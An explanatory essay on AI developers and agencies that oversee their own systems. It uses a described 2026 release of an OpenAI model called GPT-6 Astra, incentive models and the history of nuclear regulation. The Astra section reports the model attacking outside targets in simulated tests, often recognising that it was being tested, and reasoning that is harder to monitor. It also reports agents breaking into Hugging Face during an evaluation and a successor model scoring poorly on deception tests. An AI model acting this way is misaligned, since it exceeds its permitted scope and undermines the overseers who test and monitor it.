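# Institutions that both develop and police their own AI systems

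## What does it mean for an institution to police its own AI?

Self-policing is an institution's oversight of AI systems that it develops or deploys. AI companies police the models they sell, civil agencies police the software they use to make decisions about the public, and armed forces police the systems they use in the field. In each case, the institution has a conflict of interest because it stands to gain from a system and also decides whether that system is safe enough to use. The arrangement is older than AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, both promoted and licensed nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974.

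Oversight consists of measuring a system's risks, judging whether they are acceptable, stopping the system if they are not, and publishing the findings. An institution can keep all four tasks or hand some of them to outsiders. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful case for examining these tasks because the company documented it at length.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra, made by OpenAI, is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and it is very good at breaking into computers. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the unreleased model. The term comes from OpenAI's safety framework, a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Under OpenAI's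 *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met that definition and released the model two days later.

OpenAI did much of the measuring itself. The basic tool is the evaluation, a test in which a model attempts a set of tasks and a fixed rule scores the result. Some evaluations are closer to field trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that in-house experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser without hints. Astra produced a working attack in 29 hours on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to beat the official version. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system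 within 12 hours.

Outside groups also ran tests. They included the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research group Apollo Research, the security lab Irregular and four private red teams. A red team looks for a system's failures by attacking it or trying to misuse it. The four teams looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

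OpenAI's own tests of Astra gave more alarming results than outside tests on hacking ability, but less alarming results on behaviour. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's staff, who let the model run up to 64 helper agents at once, got the more alarming result. To test behaviour, OpenAI planted decoy targets near a very hard hacking task to see whether Astra would attack something outside its assignment, and it never did. The UK institute simulated hacking tests in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the tests were different.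 The institute also cautioned that Astra often suspected a simulation, which weakens the evidence. Still, OpenAI's behaviour test alone would have given too favourable a picture.

OpenAI judged the risk itself. It prepared an internal report on the safeguards, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The company also set the standard, the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was applying it to Astra that same month. The 2025 version leaves a good deal to discretion. It defines severe harm in numbers (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but it requires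 only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no figure for how small the remaining risk must be.

The power to stop the release was also internal. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and a committee of directors can halt a release, as Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). OpenAI did not stop Astra, but it delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while staff strengthened its protections, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Later that month it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model had scored poorly on tests for deception and for exceeding its instructions. Jackson (2026) gives the company credit for this decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1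 looks like a good call*. But Jackson still objects to a private company deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public, an objection that holds even if OpenAI judged correctly both times.

OpenAI also chose the contents of the system card, which came out on launch day and includes findings unfavorable to the product. One of the seven headline points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because its written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing. The safeguards section is a public summary of the internal report that omits details that could help attackers. Six days after launch, the company expanded the card's account of its limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external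 testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that require outside testers to submit publications for the company's written approval, which OpenAI says is a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy.

### Companies, agencies and armed forces

An AI company develops a system by training a model and building products around it, and deploys it by letting people use it, who may be the company's own staff. A model can do damage before the public ever sees it, and OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra's internal use as well. The release decision is therefore any decision to deploy a system, whether to the public or only inside the institution. A company's oversight is mostly the sequence of tests, reports and sign-offs that Astra went through. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, also rates the danger of its own models. In 2026 it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from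 misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

Civil agencies such as tax offices, benefits offices and police forces seldom train large models. They more often develop AI by building a scoring tool from their own records or writing the specification for a contractor. They deploy the tool by using it in real cases, for instance to pick which benefit claims an official will investigate. Officials oversee it by assessing its effects, approving its use, and withdrawing it if it treats people wrongly.

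An agency also polices itself when it buys a finished AI system and certifies its own use of it. The agency chose the product and wants the savings, and its own officials decide whether to deploy it. The vendor's safety tests don't settle whether the system is suitable for that use. For example, a language model that is harmless as a writing assistant may be a poor way to choose which tax returns to audit.

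Armed forces usually develop AI through contractors, who build to a military specification or adapt a commercial model. They deploy the systems with units for tasks ranging from maintenance planning to target selection. Oversight includes testing before a system reaches those units, legal review of new weapons, and investigation when an operation goes wrong. Much of this happens in secret, so they may publish very little of what they find.

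### Degrees of separation

Self-policing is not all or nothing. Separation of functions means giving the building and the checking of a system to different people, with different bosses, budgets or employers. It comes in degrees, which run roughly as follows from least to most separate:

1. The same person builds and checks. An engineer trains a fraud-detection model, tests it and signs it off.
2. Another team does the checking, under the same boss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership that appoints its members.
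3. The checking team reports to the board. A bank's internal audit unit examines the bank's risk controls and takes its findings to the directors, over the heads of management.
4. The developer chooses and pays an outside reviewer. A software company hires a security firm to attack its new model before launch.
5. Somebody else assigns the outside reviewer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to examine a bank and charge the bank for the work.
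6. A regulator with legal powers makes the decision. A drugmaker cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

The first half of this list is first-party review, which is review by the developer's own staff. Review by an outside body is third-party review.

A checker is independent to the degree that its job, pay, access and right to publish are outside the control of those being checked. A checker employed by another organisation may be independent in some of these respects but not others. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors (some decline) and says that payment never depends on the results. That removes the crudest kind of pressure, but the company still controls whom it invites, what they see, and for how long. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. It found little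 misbehaviour, but said this was not substantial evidence either way because the testing was short and the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

The UK institute is hard to place on the list. It belongs to a government, so OpenAI doesn't employ its staff, but it depended on OpenAI for access to the model it was testing before release. It did not manage to complete its tests of how well monitors can catch Astra during long autonomous tasks.

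### Why institutions police themselves

The best argument for self-policing is that internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, makes this argument and treats outside assessment as a complement to internal review, not a replacement. The Forum has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Astra tests support part of it. OpenAI's red-teamers could read the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users never see, and they used both to refine their attacks. One part of their automated work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

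Sometimes outsiders can't repeat the test. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it. Few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it in-house and asked outside assessors to criticise the method. OpenAI adopted some of the changes they recommended and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. This division of labour seems sensible when outsiders lack the equipment, though it leaves them dependent on evidence that the developer generated.

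The argument from knowledge is much weaker for an agency that buys its AI. Its officials have useful knowledge of the cases and the people affected, but they may know little more about the model than an outside auditor. Such an agency can have the conflict of interest without much of the expertise that is meant to make up for it.

Secrecy is another reason to keep this work in-house. During testing, Astra found flaws in real software that the makers had not yet fixed, and a full public account would have shown attackers how to exploit them. Companies also want to protect their trade secrets, as armed forces do the limits of their weapons. Sharing a powerful model with outside testers is also risky. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that model activity at two external testing partners had gone beyond the intended limits of the test. But testing in-house does not guarantee containment. That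 summer, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while attempting a hacking evaluation.

Self-policing is also quick. OpenAI issued its notice of 7 August after a few days of internal tests, having reached its conclusion the night before, and Astra was on the market within four weeks. An outside body that had to negotiate access, learn the system and clear its report would struggle to match that speed. The speed let OpenAI warn the public early, but it also helps explain why Apollo had only three days.

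Finally, the law often requires little more than self-policing. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act calls for a document setting out how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both. These rules make self-policing more visible, but the developer still writes the document. According to the news summary *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra Model Completes Voluntary U.S. Government Safety Review*, Astra also went through a government safety review before its release, but the company took part by choice.

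A legal duty to use outside reviewers would also require enough reviewers to meet demand. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the country's market for AI assurance (checking whether AI systems deserve trust) had over 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of that market.

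## Why might a developer judge its own system too leniently?

Inside knowledge improves oversight only if the people who hold it judge the risk fairly. Economists and psychologists have found several reasons why they might not. A developer may understand a danger but accept it because other people would suffer most of the harm. Or its staff may go easy on their own work while believing they are objective. Separation of functions helps with only some of these problems.

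### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. Release would bring it a benefit *B*. With probability *p*, the model will cause a disaster whose total harm is *H*, and the developer would bear a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses releases the model when

*B* > *p* × *s* × *H*

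The developer accepts any risk below *B*/(*sH*). Suppose its benefit *B* is 100, the total harm *H* from a disaster is 10,000, and its share *s* of that harm is 0.1. The developer would lose 1,000 in a disaster, so it accepts a risk of up to 10%. If it bore all the harm, it would accept only 1%. At a risk of 5%, the developer has an expected net gain of 50, while everyone else has an expected loss of 450.

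Nobody in this example has misjudged the risk, so even a perfect test showing that *p* is exactly 5% would not change the decision.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes conditions that keep *s* low. Many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition also raises *B*, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. If that threat doubles the benefit of releasing now to 200, the developer in the example will accept a risk of 20%.

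Very large harms make the problem worse because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose the developer can lose at most 1,000. If *H* rises from 10,000 to 100,000, its share of the harm falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and it still accepts a 10% risk, although a developer that bore all the harm would now stop at 0.1%. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) studies a firm that can pay for precautions well worth their cost to society but has no assets that a court could seize after an accident. The firm skips these precautions unless somebody rewards or inspects it. Insurance doesn't eliminate the problem, because no insurer would fully cover the largest accidents.

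The simple model leaves out benefits to other people. If the release were also worth 900 to users, a decision-maker who counted everyone's gains and losses would accept a 10% risk too. The developer is too lenient only if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. That seems likely for catastrophes, but less obvious for everyday failures that mostly annoy paying customers.

On this account, separation helps when it moves the release decision to someone who counts more of the harm. A safety team whose job is to protect the company faces the same *s* as the builders and should reach the same decision. To bring the wider harm into the decision, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates how much extra damage from cyberattacks a model would enable under different kinds of release. On its provisional figures for June 2026, public access to the most advanced models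 exceeded the proposed limit even with strong safeguards, and only internal use was clearly below it. Access for vetted customers could qualify if independent audits confirmed that the safeguards worked. Because the estimates rest on assumed scenarios, the ranking of the options deserves more weight than the numbers.

### Reporting the best of several tests

A developer can also underestimate *p* by repeating a test and reporting only the best result. Suppose a test catches a real hazard 80% of the time, and the developer runs it three times independently. All three runs catch the hazard 51% of the time (0.8³), so the developer can report a pass the other 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a single run. If the developer instead treated any alarm as a failure, the three runs would miss the hazard only 0.8% of the time.

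A reader of the report cannot tell whether a clean result came from a single run or was picked from three. If one system in ten has the hazard and the test never raises a false alarm, a clean result from a single run lowers the chance that the system is hazardous from 10% to about 2%. A clean result picked from three runs lowers it only to about 5%.

The 49% figure assumes that each run is an independent try, which is often wrong. Repeated tests of one model tend to miss the same things, and if they always agreed, extra runs would not help the developer at all. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how much this matters for leaderboards, public rankings of models by test score. In their reference case, Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model and released the best. Under the range of similarities they consider,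 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, so hidden selection among near-copies is less misleading than the raw count suggests but can still mislead a great deal.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that identical copies of a model received different scores on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between competing answers. A developer that could withdraw the lower score would therefore climb the ranking without improving its model. Entering different variants widened the gap. These findings concern how good a model is, not how dangerous it is, so they do not show that companies select their safety results this way. But choosing the best of several noisy safety scores would inflate the result in the same way, and would be just as tempting.

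A developer can select favorable results without meaning to. Engineers who see an alarming result may suspect a faulty set-up and run the test again, but accept a reassuring result without checking it. Selection can also happen with whole studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with positive results.

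Separating the checker from the developer helps with selective reporting if the checker runs the tests or sees a complete record of them, but not if the developer can hire three outside testers and publish only the mildest report. Better records might bring much of the same improvement without a new checker. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, would have developers disclose unreported tests on earlier versions of a model and when each audience received the results, though somebody would still have to verify that the list of tests was complete.

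### One person with two jobs

A developer is made up of many people, and those who build and check its systems respond to their own pay and prospects. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks. Paying more for one task draws attention away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking. The harder the neglected task is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and sometimes a flat wage is best.

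Managers can count launches and sales more easily than disasters that were prevented. An engineer responsible for both shipping and safety, but promoted for shipping, will probably skimp on safety checks even without wanting to. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. For an AI developer, that would mean separate checkers whose pay does not depend on launches. The case for separation is weaker where managers can measure the quality of the checking, because they can then reward both tasks directly.

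A whole agency can neglect a task in the same way, even without bonuses. In *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), Tirole considers officials who want to impress future employers or win promotion. If their superiors pay attention to only one of two tasks, the officials neglect the other. The superiors can then learn little about anyone's ability from results on the neglected task, so they have good reason to keep ignoring those results. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that American diplomats took little interest in the security of their embassies.

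Two tasks can conflict even when there is time for both, because success at one can cancel success at the other. Tirole gives the example of an official who can look for evidence for two rival policies, such as nuclear power and coal. Each search takes effort and succeeds with probability *x*. If the official finds evidence for only one policy, the government adopts it and the official earns a reward. If the official finds evidence for both or neither, nothing changes and there is no reward.

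Suppose the chance that a search succeeds, *x*, is 60%. An official who investigates one policy earns the reward 60% of the time. An official who investigates both earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The second search doubles the work and lowers the chance of earning the reward, so the official never makes it. The same is true whenever *x* is above 50%. Two advocates, each rewarded only when their own side wins, will investigate both policies if the reward is large enough.

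Tirole developed this idea with Mathias Dewatripont, and they published it in 1999 as *Advocates*. Courts work roughly this way, with a prosecutor on one side and a defence lawyer on the other. At an AI company, a single team might have to prepare both the case for releasing a model widely and the case for cancelling it. If managers give the team credit only when its work settles the matter, it will tend to make only one case well, probably the case for release, since the company has an interest in selling the model.

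A serious drawback of advocates is that they hide evidence that hurts their side. A builder who found a hazard would have no reason to tell the opposing team. Tirole adds that decisions can stall when one side conceals what it knows and the other has found nothing. Opposed teams therefore help most when managers can't judge the quality of the evidence and neither team can hide what it finds. If managers could pay for each piece of evidence regardless of which side it supported, one team would do just as well as two.

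### Checkers who side with the people they check

A separate checker can still end up serving the builders' interests. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) imagines an owner, a supervisor and a worker who makes parts. The owner sees only that the parts arrive, so the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the supervisor and the worker cannot make private deals, the owner can get honest reports by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, because the supervisor then gains nothing by lying.

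Private deals between the supervisor and the worker ruin this arrangement. Any penalty for faulty parts gives both a reason to report none and split the savings. In this extreme case, the supervisor's reports are worthless. Tirole expects the favours to usually be something other than money. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. The equivalent at an AI company might be a tester who depends on the builders for access to the next model, or hopes to join their team.

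Long relationships make such deals easier to sustain. Tirole suggests this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants and some civil servants move regularly between posts. Formal separation between the two groups should therefore matter less than whether they need each other's goodwill over many years.

Clear rules also limit how much a friendly checker can help the builders. In his later paper, Tirole explains bureaucratic rule-books as a defence against capture, in which officials serve the interests of the people they supervise, because officials without discretion cannot do them favours. By the same reasoning, builders have more to gain from a sympathetic checker under a loosely worded safety framework like OpenAI's than under one that sets a numerical limit on risk. But rigid rules suit AI poorly because its dangers change every few months.

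Dividing the checking among several bodies is another defence, but it makes sense only if some of them might fail in their duty. As Laffont and Tirole (1989) point out in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, restricting officials who were certain to act in the public interest could only do harm. Laffont and Martimort (1999) show in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that splitting tasks and information among several regulators can limit capture even if none of them is wholly public-spirited. Hiriart and colleagues explain that each regulator lacks some of the information the others hold, which makes a secret bargain with the firm harder to strike.

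Hiriart and colleagues propose that one body inspect a firm before any accident and another investigate afterwards. A single body doing both jobs could agree to overlook the firm's carelessness at either stage. With a separate investigator, the inspector and the firm risk having their deal exposed. Canada made a similar change in aviation. Its Department of Transport set safety standards, ran airports and investigated crashes until concern about its independence led the government to create the Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The model implies that the people who approved an AI system's release should not lead the investigation when it goes wrong. This reason for separating the roles applies only if monitors might collude with the firm.

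### Bias that people do not notice

All these models assume that people are aware of what they are doing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. They write about accountants who audit companies' finances, but AI evaluators also make judgment calls about the work of an organisation that wants a particular answer.

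Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors are more lenient towards a company that hires them. The 139 auditors, all from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

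The gap is modest but notable, since no real client was involved and nobody had to defend a decision. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". On a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

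A second experiment tested whether people could drop the bias if they were paid for accuracy. The researchers put 112 volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated what the company was really worth. They earned a bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

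The agents knew their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. How the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from a high or low price.

In a third experiment, the researchers paid all the agents a fixed fee and varied how well they knew their clients. The bias appeared again ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but in a sample this small the difference could easily be due to chance. More than half of all the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, and only a quarter were right.

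The participants were mostly young volunteers playing for a few dollars, and pricing a company differs from judging whether a model is dangerous. Still, the results suggest that better incentives may not solve the problem. Moore and colleagues argue that harsher penalties for fraud do little about a bias that people can't see in themselves. Disclosure may not work either. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that auditors who disclose a conflict of interest might become more biased, and that investors don't know how to correct for it. They also thought stricter accounting standards would achieve little, because even slight ambiguity leaves room for bias. AI evaluation has plenty of ambiguity, as when staff must decide whether an odd result reflects a real danger or a badly designed test.

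If this account is right, a checker needs to have no stake in the answer from the start. Moving a builder to the safety team for a month would not be enough, because people carry the arguments they made in one role into the next. Fixed pay would not be enough either if the checker still felt accountable to the developer. Separating the checker from the developer should help most when the checker answers to someone who only wants to know the truth. Researchers examined this prediction in a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

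### Reasons to keep the roles together

Developers give some weight to the harm they cause. In the release model, raising *s* makes the developer stricter, and Hiriart and colleagues list customer boycotts, refused permits and tighter future regulation, as well as fines, among the pressures that could raise it. Conscience also raises *s*, since a manager who cares about strangers counts harm that the company would never pay for. If these pressures raise *s* from 0.1 to 0.5, the highest risk the developer will accept falls from 10% to 2%. At *s* = 1, an outside decision-maker with the same information could not improve on the developer's decision. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the model, although a company might also hold back a flawed product for ordinary commercial reasons.

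Reputation and liability restrain a developer only if people can trace the harm to it. They also give the company a reason to hide evidence of a hazard, especially when it would lose a lot if the hazard became known. Stronger penalties could therefore make release decisions more careful but published findings less reliable. Conscience doesn't encourage secrecy, but it offers little protection against a bias that the developer mistakes for objectivity.

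Separating builders from checkers may also lead the builders to share less information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by Aghion and Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. Giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but reduces their superiors' control. Builders who expect an outsider to overrule them may stop looking for problems, or stop mentioning the ones they find. The outsider would then have the formal power to stop a release but would base the decision on what the builders chose to show.

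Suppose an internal team hears about 90% of serious hazards because the builders talk to it freely, but acts on only 60% of those. It stops 54% of the hazards. An outside checker that finds only half the hazards but acts on all of those stops 50%, slightly fewer than the lenient internal team. If the internal team acted on only half of what it heard, it would stop 45%, and the outside checker would be the better choice. Separating the checker from the builders is worthwhile when the checker's greater willingness to act outweighs the loss of information. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real rates for AI developers, though banks and aircraft makers have long faced the same trade-off.

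One way to soften the trade-off is to place outside assessors inside the company, as METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has done in pilot projects. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much these assessors should publish. Developers may be more willing to let assessors in if the findings stay private, but then outsiders can't judge the quality of the review, and the company faces no public pressure to fix what it found. A compromise would give the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request the removal of sensitive details, while the assessors kept editorial control. The assessors would then have more independence than OpenAI's contracts give its external testers.

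## What happened when one agency promoted and regulated the same industry?

Governments have often asked a single agency both to help an industry grow and to keep it safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission, Japan's nuclear regulator and the US Minerals Management Service all had both roles, and their governments reorganised all three after disasters or years of criticism. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation that later became a book, compared 144 US agencies and found that those with combined roles performed worse. Carrigan found little sign that they neglected regulation for their other work, although the failures of the three agencies above are usually blamed on promotion crowding out safety.

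### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic technology, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and gave the AEC two more jobs: encouraging companies to build reactors and protecting the public from them. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, Walker (2000), a government historian, explains that American leaders were in a hurry to develop nuclear power because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would pull ahead and wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses, and that a shortage of electricity had little to do with it.

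Electricity companies were wary of nuclear power because reactors were expensive and an accident could ruin a company. The Atomic Energy Commission offered them subsidies, research in its own laboratories and seven years without the usual fuel charges. Meanwhile, its regulatory staff had to write safety rules for reactors, which few people had operated. They could not set universal standards, so they judged each application separately. A company got a construction permit if it could give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk. It could settle the remaining safety questions later, before applying for an operating licence.

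In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It would be far more complex than the water-cooled reactors engineers knew best. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the AEC privately that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

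That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the experts' doubts. The AEC refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency only if the committee kept it secret. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily approve a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The reactor eventually ran, and in 1966 a blockage in its cooling system melted part of the fuel, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

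After the dispute, congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it for the time being, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. In 1957 Congress instead wrote the expert committee into law, made its licensing reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because the same law included something it badly wanted, $500 million of government accident insurance per reactor on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer. The insurance guaranteed victims some compensation. It also moved part of the cost of an accident from reactor owners to taxpayers, which lowers *s* in the release model.

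According to Walker, the AEC's staff drew on the best science available, and the agency admitted publicly that accidents could happen. But its officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that somebody would build the reactors. Congress encouraged this attitude. Chet Holifield, who called Strauss reckless over the Detroit permit, had proposed a law that same year to make the AEC build six pilot plants as fast as possible.

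The AEC lost public trust during the 1960s. Fallout from weapons tests had made people afraid of radiation, and protests helped stop plants in the middle of New York City and near the San Andreas fault in California. According to the NRC's *Our History*, critics called the AEC's rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. Experts also argued bitterly over whether emergency cooling systems would work. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies.

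### What the split changed

On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split up the Atomic Energy Commission. Regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Promotion went to an energy research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history of the breakup, follows both halves.

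The law gave the NRC its own research office and five commissioners, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. According to the NRC's blog, its staff also had more freedom over regulatory decisions than the AEC's staff had. Most importantly, rejecting a reactor no longer made the agency's own development programme look like a failure.

Separating regulation from promotion did not make the regulator better at foreseeing accidents. In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. No major release of dangerous radiation followed, but the NRC afterward focused much more on operator training and on how small equipment failures can grow into severe accidents. It had overlooked these problems even though it had no duty to promote nuclear power.

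### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The 1974 law separated the NRC from the agency that promoted nuclear power, but it did not make the NRC independent of presidents who wanted more nuclear power. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. According to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, the NRC can now publish a draft rule only after it and the White House agree on the text, and the president settles any disagreement. Steve Burns, a former NRC chair, said this had made the process less transparent. The review has also delayed some rules, including a long-awaited one on fusion power.

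A second order, in May 2025, gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as telling the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which sounds a lot like the AEC's instructions in 1954.

The White House also dismissed a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, though his term ran until 2029. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* reports a remark attributed to an administration official posted at the NRC, who expected the agency to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. By January 2026 Republicans held three of the five seats, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026*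 (2026). That is within the legal limit. The 1974 structure remains, but a commissioner who can be dismissed mid-term is in a weak position to resist the president.

In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support their applications with data from demonstration reactors run under the energy and war departments (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Evidence from a department that promotes nuclear power can therefore count towards the regulator's decision. Applicants must still point out any differences in design, site or hazards, and the NRC says it will judge safety independently. Reusing good test data is sensible if the NRC has the time and freedom to question it.

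In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose warning the AEC had overridden in 1956. The committee will now focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supports the change. The Detroit breeder would presumably still have qualified for review, but the effect of the change depends heavily on who decides which designs count as novel.

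After a year of these reforms, the NRC (2026) describes itself as "built for speed without sacrificing safety". The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* argues that the orders expose safety decisions to political aims. It objects, for example, that the NRC must consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits, although both have reasons to want AI adopted faster, and AI data centres need power. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that the safety record will not settle this argument for many years.

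### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Critics immediately blamed the regulator's position inside the ministry, as Carrigan recounts, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for the two to be separated. In September 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry, took over regulation.

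The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could knock out all the plant's electricity but had not fixed the problem. TEPCO resisted new safety rules, and the regulators, who had long insisted that the plants were safe, were reluctant to write them.

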